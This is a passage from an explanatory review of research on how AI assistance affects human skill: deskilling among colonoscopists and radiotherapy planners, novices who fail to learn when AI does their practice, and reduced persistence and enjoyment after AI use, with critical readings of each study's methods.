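But the experienced doctors seem to have gained little from the AI. They found polyps slightly less often with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that they may have been reluctant to use it. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. A doctor who pays little attention to the AI's suggestions delegates little to it and has no reason to get worse when it is removed. The trial may therefore show only that an AI doctors largely ignore does not harm their skills.

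### How far the Polish and Norwegian results disagree

The fall was significant in Poland but not in the larger, more recent trial in Norway, yet a direct comparison of the two estimates doesn't support the conclusion that the trial refuted the earlier study. Odds ratios are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale, where the 95% interval is symmetrical and its width divided by 3.92 gives the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty.

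Poland: ln 0.69 = −0.37, standard error 0.13

Norway (experienced doctors): ln 0.93 = −0.07, standard error 0.10

difference ÷ its standard error = 0.30 ÷ √(0.13² + 0.10²) ≈ 1.8

Researchers usually want this figure to reach about 2 before they say that two results differ. Any true odds ratio between 0.76 and 0.89 would lie inside both intervals. For a doctor whose detection rate starts at 28%, that means a fall of roughly two to five percentage points, which would matter to patients and which the Norwegian trial could easily have missed.

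This calculation is rough. The standard errors account for differences in how many growths each doctor finds, but probably not for differences in how much AI affects each doctor. With only six experienced doctors studied in Norway, the real uncertainty could be much larger.

The Norwegian study also differed from the Polish one in counting only patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm. If the Polish doctors mainly missed small adenomas, as the steady number of advanced adenomas suggests, the same decline in Norway would barely have shown up.

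The most important difference between the studies is whether the doctors could expect the AI to come back. In Poland they worked without it on some days while still using it on others, but in Norway they worked without it after the researchers had taken it away. Skill loss should lower detection in both countries, whereas a lapse should mainly affect doctors who still expect the help to return. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the Polish effect was real but fades once the AI has gone. The experienced doctors' AI-free colonoscopies came about four months after their AI-assisted ones, on average, so the overall result would not reveal a lapse in the first week or two.

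This explanation would reconcile the two results, but nobody has tested it. A proper test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then take the AI away and report detection rates each week. If the AI group started lower, catching up within days would mean they had lapsed, while staying lower for months would mean they had lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors switch between working with and without AI, but if they switched quickly, the trials would provide little evidence of whether an effect lasts.

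### Three years of AI at a Japanese hospital

A study from Japan makes the lapse explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed colonoscopies at one hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so, as in Poland, only some colonoscopies used it. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and tracked detection with a running total of each doctor's successes and failures.

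Doctors' adenoma detection rates without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI arrived kept improving in the rooms without it, and those with lower rates stayed about the same. If doctors lapse whenever they lack help they expect, these results should have shown some sign of it.

However, three years is long enough for doctors to improve for reasons unrelated to AI, and gradual improvement could hide a small lapse. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. The doctors in the Polish study were all experienced and still had the AI on other days, but the editorial describes it as a study of AI withdrawal in which less experienced doctors did worst.

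A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and towards trivial ones. In the same data, doctors found more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. Such distraction seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, since cancers are hard to miss. Patients were not randomly assigned to rooms, so more of the seriously ill may have ended up in rooms without AI.

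The letter does expose a weakness in the adenoma detection rate. A patient with one tiny adenoma counts the same as a patient with a large one that is close to becoming cancer, so the rate can stay level while doctors get worse at finding the most dangerous growths. For the same reason, a fall in the rate does not prove that more patients will develop cancer.

Recent reviews have not settled the question. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on deskilling in colonoscopy inconsistent. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) searched the literature on AI and diagnosis up to August 2026 and concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI "does not establish how large or lasting such effects are". *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who carry out ultrasound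 scans.

### Cancer specialists who describe their intuition as rusting

Detection rates can't show how a doctor's thinking changes. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) spent a year with 42 staff of a North American hospital system who plan radiation treatment for cancer. Each plan has to deliver enough radiation to kill the tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. Software had started to draft a first plan for the staff to review and adjust, which made planning about 15% faster.

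After some months, a senior oncologist told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complex plan, but now he did so less often. One of the dosimetrists, who draw up the detailed plans, used to produce three or four by hand and choose between them, but with the software she often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

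Ehsan and colleagues call this "demonstrable deskilling", which is too strong. They asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI during a workshop, and it took them longer than it used to, but an informal exercise with so few people proves little. The staff's own accounts are also weaker evidence than detection rates, but they are useful because they describe both loss and lapse. Making fewer plans before choosing one is a change of habit that the dosimetrist could reverse immediately. Becoming slower at planning by hand sounds more like skill loss, and one participant said it was as if they had "unlearned" techniques they once knew by heart.

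### What hospitals could do

Siddique recommends that doctors do some colonoscopies with the AI off, and one member of the radiation staff similarly makes at least one plan a week without the software. This is a sensible precaution against skill loss but less promising against a lapse. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, far more than any hospital would schedule as practice, and their detection rate still fell.

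A hospital could also avoid lapses by leaving the AI on all the time. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. But that was because the surgeons' own methods had improved. The Polish doctors found no more adenomas with AI than before it arrived, so leaving it on would not obviously have made up for what they had lost.

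If the problem is attention, it may help more to have doctors commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. A physicist in Ehsan and colleagues' study turned this into a weekly bet. Before running the software, everyone on the team guesses what it will propose, and whoever comes closest wins a coffee.

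## Skills never learned: novices who start with AI

The doctors in the colonoscopy studies had all looked for adenomas without AI before it was introduced, so researchers could compare their later detection rates with their earlier ones. A trainee who uses AI from the first colonoscopy has no earlier unaided rate for comparison, so a failure to learn to find adenomas alone is harder to detect than a loss of skill.

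It can even look like progress. Suppose a new programmer can fix 10% of a set of faults by hand on joining a firm, and 30% after a year of working with a coding agent. Tests at the start and end of the year would show an improvement. But if the programmer would have reached 60% without the agent, the shortfall is 30 points. To measure the shortfall, researchers need a comparison group of similar beginners who practise without the tool:

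failure to learn = unassisted score after practice without the tool − unassisted score after practice with it

An employer has no comparison group once everyone uses the tool. Records of how people use AI are little help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that they come mostly from people who are already skilled and do not show who is learning what. The paper also notes that a professional can be an expert in one area and a beginner in another. A programmer with fifteen years' experience who takes up an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code) is learning again, so experienced workers can fail to learn too.

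### Junior work as training

In many professions, people learn by doing the simpler parts of the job. A junior programmer who fixes a minor fault also learns how the system works and how it tends to break. An AI agent may fix the fault just as well, but then nobody learns from it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, describe this as a shortcut to the end of the task that skips most of the learning. In most of the workplace studies they review, AI raises output most for less experienced workers, so the people with the strongest reason to use it are often the ones who most need the practice.

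The effect on the supply of experts would take years to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, who each train for ten years and then work for 25. Every year 40 retire and 40 newly trained people replace them. If AI takes over so much junior work that only 20 beginners in each new intake become experts, the number of experts stays at 1,000 for ten years, because the people qualifying began their training before the change. It then falls by 20 a year for 25 years, to 500. If the profession decides at any point that it has too few experts, it has to wait ten years for the next full intake to qualify.

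A single firm has little reason to prevent this. If it gives juniors tasks that an agent could do, it pays for slower work, and a competitor may hire them once they are good. The shortage would be harmless if AI had meanwhile halved the need for experts. But if the profession still relies on people to check AI's output, it matters whether beginners who work with AI learn enough to do so.

### Programmers who learned a library with AI

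Shen and Tamkin tested this on 52 programmers. More than half had programmed for seven years or more, but none had used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that was able to write complete and correct code for both programs. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without help from AI.

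The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner. That difference could be due to chance, although four people in the other group ran out of time on the second program and nobody in the AI group did.

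The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors. The typical programmer without AI had run into three errors during the task, compared with one in the AI group. Many were typing mistakes, which teach little. But some came from misunderstanding how Trio runs several tasks together, which programmers had to work out before their code would run, and the quiz covered the same ideas. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown by type of question, so the result is less certain than the overall gap, but it concerns the ability a person needs most when checking an agent's code.

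They also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
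| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so these scores don't show that anyone can avoid the harm by asking for explanations. The highest score also comes from only two people. However, programmers who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it, which suggests that understanding matters more than effort.

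The session took about an hour. The participants earned a flat fee, were told to work as fast as they could and would probably never need Trio again. An employee who expected to use the library for years might pay more attention. On the other hand, a chat assistant leaves the user more to do than a coding agent, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further. It may also be hard to keep beginners away from AI. In the first two pilot studies, 35% and then about 25% of the people told to work without it used it anyway.

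### An open chatbot and a guided tutor

The mathematics experiment that Cash and colleagues described was much larger. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran it with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

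Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third group had a tutor built on the same model. The researchers gave this tutor the correct solutions and common student mistakes, and instructed it to give hints but not the answer.

Students without AI averaged 28 out of 100 on the practice problems. The open chatbot raised this average by 14 points, or 48%, and the tutor raised it by 36 points, or 127%. On the exam, students who had practised without AI averaged 32. Those who had practised with the chatbot scored 5 points, or 17%, lower, and those who had practised with the tutor scored about the same as students without AI.

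The chatbot's mistakes don't seem to explain most of the harm to learning, although it gave the right answer only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues tested it. If wrong answers had misled the students, they should have done worst on exam problems that matched the practice problems where the chatbot often erred. But for reasoning errors, by far the most common kind, the harm was about the same whether the chatbot was usually right or usually wrong. There was weak evidence that its arithmetic errors did extra harm. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch", noting that the message students sent most often was "What is the answer?"

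Like the Finnish accountants, the students did not notice the effect. Those with the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

A university course in writing mathematical proofs produced a milder result. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026), 75 students chosen at random got access to an AI chatbot and feedback tool before their 78 classmates did. Their homework scores rose by about 2.6 points, but on a midterm exam without AI they averaged 70.0, against 71.5 for their classmates, a difference that could easily be chance.

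### Making help more expensive

Participants in both the programming and school experiments could ask the AI for help for free, but Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) charged for it in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. They had 124 American graduates solve puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. The participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some could get help, then alone again. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and points were worth money. Each request for help cost either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point and revealed where one object belonged, with no explanation.

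People who paid the lower price asked for help 6.7 times on average, and those who paid the higher price 3.3 times. Everyone got better at the puzzles. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. One would expect this order if help gets in the way of learning, but the evidence for it is weak. Wu and colleagues used a lenient test for the difference in requests and for the difference in improvement between cheap help and no help, and neither would meet the usual standard.

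In the last phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group was slower than the people without AI. It took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with their 92, a statistically significant difference.

Wu and colleagues also recorded how long people worked on each puzzle before asking for help. Those who spent a larger share of the time working alone improved more, whereas the number of requests did not predict improvement once the researchers adjusted for initial ability. Someone who works on a puzzle for two minutes before asking for a hint may therefore learn more than someone who asks immediately, even if both ask once. But people chose when to ask, so the link could also reflect differences in interest or patience.

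### Experiments in which AI did no harm

Other experiments have found no harm, or even a benefit, after people lost access to the AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. Participants had to study several sources, work out what was wrong and write a reply with a solution. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which greatly improved their replies. Straight afterwards, everyone had to state the root cause of the problem and answer questions about the case without the assistant.

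People who had used AI did no worse on these questions than those who hadn't, and those with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. As in the puzzle experiment, effort seemed to matter. Heavy users of the assistant wrote good replies even when they put in little effort, but only those who worked hard did much better on the questions afterwards.

The result is good evidence that people did not just paste the assistant's answer and forget it. It is weaker evidence about whether they became better at solving business problems, because the questions were about the case they had just worked on. Someone could have read the cause of the problem in the assistant's reply and remembered it for five minutes. Cruces and colleagues do not treat the questions as a general test of skill formation.

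Contractor and Reyes (2026) set a tougher test in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* by retesting students a week later. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about and write an essay on blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. About half could use ChatGPT or any other AI. On a test immediately afterwards, students without AI got 56% of the questions right, and those allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later, when nobody had help, the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. The AI group also wrote clearer and more relevant essays.

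Cheating explains some of the immediate gain, since students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for at most about a third of the gain. How the students spent their time also contributed. Both groups worked for about as long, but the AI did some of the drafting, so the AI group spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, which helped because the test was about the topic.

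This result may be more favourable than ordinary coursework would produce. The students in the laboratory had little else to do with the time the AI saved them, so they studied. At home they might have finished early and gone out. Contractor and Reyes make the same point, and warn that their result doesn't imply that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

A workplace study also points to a benefit. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant. According to Cruces and colleagues' summary, the agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and novices and less skilled agents resolved 30 to 34% more. The agents kept some of these gains when the assistant went down. These outages were an unplanned test of unassisted performance on the job itself rather than on a quiz.

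Customer support may suit this kind of learning. An agent handles similar problems repeatedly, sees what the assistant suggests and soon finds out whether the customer is satisfied. With enough repetition, the agent may remember what to say. A programmer who accepts several hundred lines of working code also gets an example, but can use it without reading it, and the next task may require something different. The outages also do not show how much the agents would have learned from the same months of practice without AI.

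### What the AI does and what the test measures

The experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they gave people different kinds of help and then tested different things.

| Experiment | Help from the AI | Later test without AI | Result compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Code or explanations | Understanding and debugging the same library | Worse |
| Bastani and colleagues, chatbot | Answers or explanations | Similar problems | Worse |
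| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Hints | Similar problems | About the same |
| Wu and colleagues | Parts of the answer | New puzzles of the same kind | As accurate, but slower if help had been cheap |
| Cruces and colleagues | Analysis and drafting | Questions about the same case | The same or slightly better |
| Contractor and Reyes | Explanations and drafting | Facts and an essay on the same topic | Better |

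People tend to learn less when the AI supplies answers than when it supplies explanations. Contractor and Reyes compared their result with estimates from 13 other randomised experiments and found an average benefit of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from experiments in which the AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains from those in which it acted as a coach. In their own experiment, students who mostly had the AI write for them produced much better essays on the first day, but the advantage was gone a week later.

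The results also depend on which skill the test measures. In the Turkish school, the chatbot solved equations and the exam asked students to solve similar ones. At Middlebury, AI mostly explained the topic or drafted text, and the knowledge test required no writing. Delegating one part of a task can leave more time to learn another. A junior lawyer who uses AI to format documents may learn more law, but one who uses it to find the weak points in a contract gets less practice at finding them.

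Neither explanation is proven. In most of these studies people could choose between answers and explanations, and those who chose explanations may have differed from those who chose answers. Bastani and colleagues assigned the chatbot and the tutor at random, but the tutor both withheld answers and had the correct solutions to work from. The results do not show how much each of these helped. Contractor and Reyes found that students who mostly had the AI write for them scored somewhat higher on the knowledge test a week later than students without AI. That gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, or from the larger gain among students who had used AI for explanations.

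Whether AI appears to help or harm learning also depends on the comparison group. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) recommends comparing AI-assisted practice with both ordinary practice and no practice, and testing people later on material they have not seen. The students in Turkey who used the chatbot learned less than those who practised alone, but they may still have learned more than if they had not practised at all. For a junior programmer, the right comparison depends on what the employer would otherwise do. If an agent takes over tasks that the junior would have done by hand, the right comparison is with ordinary practice. If it lets the junior attempt tasks that would otherwise have gone to a senior colleague, the right comparison is with no practice, and the junior may learn more with the agent than without it.

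### Effects over months and years

Most of these tests took place within minutes of using the AI, and the one at Middlebury after a week, but becoming a good programmer or doctor takes years. A small shortfall after an hour could disappear once the learner meets the same problem again without help, or grow if later skills depend on ones the learner never acquired.

The longest study suggests that the learning penalty can grow over time. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) tracked 26,811 Chinese school students over 30 months and compared score changes between those who had started using AI and those who had not yet started. Homework scores rose by 18%, and the average time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes, as The Decoder reports. Within six months, scores on monthly exams without AI had dropped by 20%. Scores on the entrance exams for high school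 and university fell by 18% and 24%, but the full drop took about two years to appear.

This delay may arise because a monthly exam covers recent lessons, whereas an entrance exam covers several years of them. A student who started using AI three months before the entrance exam had learned most of the material without it. If this explanation is right, an experiment lasting an hour or a term would miss much of the damage.

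According to the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, the students all lived in one county and started using AI on their own rather than being randomly assigned to it. Some may have turned to it because they were already losing interest in school or falling behind, in which case their scores might have dropped anyway. Strömberg and colleagues can compare each student's scores before and after they started using AI, but they cannot fully rule this out. Contractor and Reyes note that the losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it. This fits the idea that these students were having AI do the work, and it resembles what happened with the open chatbot in Turkey.

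Nobody has run a comparable study of people entering a profession. The schools in China could detect the drop because their students took a monthly exam without AI. A software firm does not normally test its junior programmers this way, so it may learn what they can do alone only when the agent fails and they have to find the fault themselves.

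## Motivation: whether people keep trying when a tool does the core work

When a coding agent fails and a junior programmer has to find the fault, their success depends on how long they keep looking as well as on what they know. Someone who gives up after five minutes fails just as someone who never learned to debug does, so low motivation can look like low skill in a test. Low motivation may also cause skill loss, because people who don't want to do a task by hand practice it less.

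Three kinds of motivation matter here. *Persistence* means carrying on with a hard task. *Enjoyment* of the work for its own sake, which psychologists call intrinsic motivation, would lead someone to do the work even if they didn't need the money. *Willingness to practise* means being ready to spend time on a skill that the job no longer requires. These can change separately. For example, a pilot may find simulator drills dull and still do them every month, and a programmer who loves writing code may hand it to an agent to meet a deadline.

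People who persist less get less practice at difficult problems, from which they often learn the most. People who enjoy a task less may also hand more of it over. For example, a programmer who has stopped liking debugging might let an agent do it. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes how this could reinforce itself. People enjoy demanding work partly because mastering something difficult makes them feel competent. If AI gives them good results for little effort, they have fewer such experiences and less reason to take on demanding work. Willingness to practise becomes important once the job provides no practice, because workers then keep the skill only if they choose to use it or an employer makes them.

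### Three experiments on giving up

The best evidence on persistence comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues' *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments and randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked on 12 increasingly hard fraction problems and then three more as a test. About half had an assistant based on GPT-5 for the first 12. It already had the solutions, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everyone then did the three test problems without the assistant. Participants could skip any problem. Liu and colleagues told them that wrong answers carried no penalty and that their pay did not depend on their score.

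The second experiment, with 667 people, used fractions again but began with a short test that participants took without AI. The third, with 201 people, used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. For each question, participants read two short texts and had to say how the author of one would respond to the other. The table shows the results after participants lost access to the AI. The last column is calculated from the two before it, with each skipped problem counted as a wrong answer.

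| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Right when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | Had used AI | 57% | 20% | 71% |
| | No AI | 74% | 11% | 83% |
| 2. Fractions | Had used AI | 71% | 10% | 79% |
| | No AI | 77% | 7% | 83% |
| 3. Reading | Had used AI | 76% | 8% | 83% |
| | No AI | 89% | 1% | 90% |

People who had used AI solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more problems, though in the second experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

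The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues tried to remove people who could not do fractions by excluding anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. Exclusions, including a few for inattention, removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so more weak participants probably remained in the AI group. The second experiment avoided this problem by basing exclusions on the short initial test, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six.

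### How much of the gap is giving up

The two measures in the table are connected:

share solved = share attempted × share right when attempted

In the first experiment, the AI group attempted 80% of the test problems and got 71% of those right, so it solved 57% of all the problems. If it had attempted 89%, like the other group, with the same accuracy, it would have solved about 63%. Skipping therefore explains about six points of the 17-point gap, and wrong answers explain the other 11. By the same calculation, skipping explains between two and three points of the six-point gap in the second experiment and about six of the 13 points in the third. These estimates of the effect of skipping may be too high, since people tend to skip problems they would have got wrong.

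Lack of practice is a simpler explanation for the wrong answers than low effort, though low effort may account for some of them. The people without AI had just worked through a dozen fraction problems by hand, seeing the correct answer whenever they made a mistake. In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared among the practice problems, so anyone who had copied the answer during practice had to work it out for the first time in the test. Lack of practice explains the reading result less well, because five practice questions are unlikely to make an adult much better at reading.

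Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation that doesn't depend on ability, because guessing carried no penalty. But fraction problems take more effort for someone out of practice, who may therefore skip them more readily even if they are as motivated as before. To separate loss of motivation from lack of practice, researchers could give both groups the same amount of unaided practice and then test them on a different kind of task.

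### People who asked for answers

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the people who had no AI. Similarly, in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who asked about concepts learned more than those who had the assistant do the coding.

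Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison may not show cause and effect, because people chose how to use the assistant. The problem seems serious, because the 37 people who said they had not used the assistant solved 89% of the test problems, while the group without AI solved 77%, even though both groups had practised alone. People who turned down help were apparently better at fractions or more interested in them, and the initial test of three easy problems had not detected this. Similarly, some of the people who asked for answers might have done badly anyway.

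### What 15 minutes can show

Each session lasted about 15 minutes, and the test came immediately after the AI was removed. Participants had been told that the assistant would not always be available, but not when they would lose it. The drop could therefore be a lapse of the kind that may have affected the Polish doctors, and might disappear after ten more problems. Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or whether daily use would strengthen or weaken it.

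The flat payment also limits what the experiments show about professionals. Someone who earns $3.40 whatever they answer has little reason to struggle with a fraction, while a doctor with a patient, or a programmer whose employer's website is down, has strong reasons to keep going. But most participants did try every problem, and those without AI were paid the same way, so pay alone cannot explain the difference between the groups.

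Irritation might explain part of it. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), people assigned to study without a language model were more likely to drop out than people who had one. Those who dropped out mostly cited illness or their schedules, but the researchers infer that being denied the AI had reduced their motivation. If so, disappointment can reduce motivation even in people who have not grown used to AI during the study. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, only the AI group lost something valuable when the test began. In the second and third experiments, the other participants also lost a side panel, but it held only worked solutions they had already seen or general reading tips.

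Liu and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that AI changes how long people expect a task to take. After a few answers that arrive in seconds, three minutes with pencil and paper feels slow, so people hand over the next task too and get even less used to working alone. The other is that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do, so they give up on problems they could have solved. Researchers could distinguish these by asking people, before each problem, how likely they are to solve it. People who give up because the work feels slow should still expect to succeed, while people who underestimate their ability should not.

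A student interviewed for *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), a study of introductory programming courses, seems to fit the second explanation. The student thought that working without AI would make them "more inclined to succeed", because they would be relying on their own knowledge, but said in the same interview that they would "probably fail" without it.

### Programmers who avoid working without AI

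Experienced programmers also seem reluctant to go back to working without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment from August 2025 in which 57 open-source developers proposed tasks from their own projects. METR then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI on it, and one finished none of these tasks.

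One developer compared doing too much work "the old fashioned way" to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. This fits the idea that AI changes how long people think tasks should take, but a person who takes a taxi can still walk, and may be right to prefer the taxi. Another developer avoided proposing tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR paid by the hour, so doing such a task without AI would have earned this developer ten times as much, but it would also have taken 18 more hours that they could have spent on something else. METR thinks developers held tasks back mainly because they expected AI to speed them up a lot, and that a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also contributed.

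These developers had a median of ten years' experience, so most had presumably once done 20-hour tasks by hand without complaint, and they may still be able to. But if they always choose the two-hour version, they lose the practice, whether they choose it out of impatience or good sense.

### Enjoyment of the work

People tend to say they enjoy work less when AI has done part of it. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked people who used AI at least twice a week to recall a creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, intrinsic motivation among 201 Americans averaged 4.93 for the work made alone and 4.08 for the work made with AI. Among 250 people in Britain, the averages were 4.81 and 4.21.

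AI may have reduced their motivation, but people may also choose AI for projects they care less about. Among the Americans, 20 of the works made alone were crafts, hobbies or do-it-yourself projects, compared with four of those made with AI. In the first study, people were also less motivated by money and recognition when they used AI, as we would expect if they cared less about those projects in general. In addition, one of the questions on intrinsic motivation asked whether people had made the work to express their true selves, and they would rate a work partly written by a machine lower on that even if they enjoyed making it.

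An experiment by Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025), which Carson and colleagues cite, avoids some of these problems by measuring motivation over time. It found that people's intrinsic motivation fell further, and their boredom rose more, after working with generative AI than after relying on their own effort. This result is more worrying for skills than the recalled projects are, because it concerns how people feel afterwards, when they may have to work without AI. The experiment doesn't show whether someone who uses AI every day becomes steadily more bored or gets used to the change.

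The effect on enjoyment seems to depend on which part of the work people give up. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone and then, on another day, a new one with ChatGPT. They randomly assigned the students to three groups. In the first, the AI thought of the idea and outlined, wrote and edited the story, and the students could only approve or reject the results. In the second, the students planned the story and the AI wrote and edited it. The third group worked with the AI at every stage.

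The students who could only approve or reject were less satisfied than the other two groups. Their stories also got worse ratings than those of the students who worked with the AI throughout, so some students in the approve-or-reject group may have been unhappy with the story itself. The experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, an old model, and a better one might have written stories they liked more, but that would not necessarily make approving them more enjoyable. The rules were also stricter than in most jobs, since Hosanagar and Ahn told these students not to suggest their own ideas.

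AI can also make work more enjoyable. In the Middlebury experiment, Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI enjoyed learning more than students without it, perhaps because they could spend more of their time reading and less writing.

The introductory programming students felt a loss, but some described it as small. One said that AI took away the feeling of having done something "on my own", while another felt less accomplished "by a little bit". Such feelings matter most for people who would otherwise write programs in their spare time, because a student who programs only to pass the course may feel less proud and still do as much work.

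### Practising what the job no longer needs

Few people have a practical reason to practise something their tools do well. In *Stack Underflow* (The New Atlantis, summer 2026), a software engineer at a large technology company who has been coding for more than ten years describes trying a coding test, partly for fun. The engineer could have explained the solution to someone else but got stuck almost at once when writing it out, and "gave up and shut the laptop."

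The engineer in this scene had lost at least quick access to a skill and then did not persist, two things that researchers find hard to separate. Nobody knows whether an hour with a textbook would have brought the skill back. The essay is one person's testimony, and a magazine is more likely to publish a programmer who is alarmed than one who took the same test and passed. The essay is more informative about incentives. Managers at large companies tell engineers to use AI in everything they do, and engineers understand that their jobs may depend on it. Engineers who spend an afternoon coding by hand look slow at what their managers measure.

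The engineer nonetheless expects the very best programmers to keep understanding the code beneath the AI's output. An employee quoted in Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says this is difficult because, when producing something is so quick, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something."

Some professionals make the effort, and competition seems to be part of the reason. Varanasi and colleagues asked professional writers how far they saw generative AI as a rival and as a collaborator. They also asked whether the writers put more or less effort into 21 skills, such as developing a character's voice or persuading a client, than before they used AI. Writers who saw AI as a rival reported putting more effort into maintaining their skills. Those who saw it as a collaborator reported being more productive and more satisfied with their jobs. Those who saw it strongly as both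 reported high productivity and a lot of effort on their skills, but less satisfaction than writers who saw it only as a collaborator.

Varanasi and colleagues conclude that collaborating with AI erodes writers' skills in the long term. Their survey cannot show this, because they asked writers about effort only once and never tested their writing. The survey also does not show that seeing AI as a rival makes people practise, since writers who already cared a lot about their craft may have been most likely to resent a machine that imitates it. It does suggest that enjoyment and practice do not always go together. The writers who worked hardest on their skills may have been worried about their jobs, while contented writers had less reason to practise.

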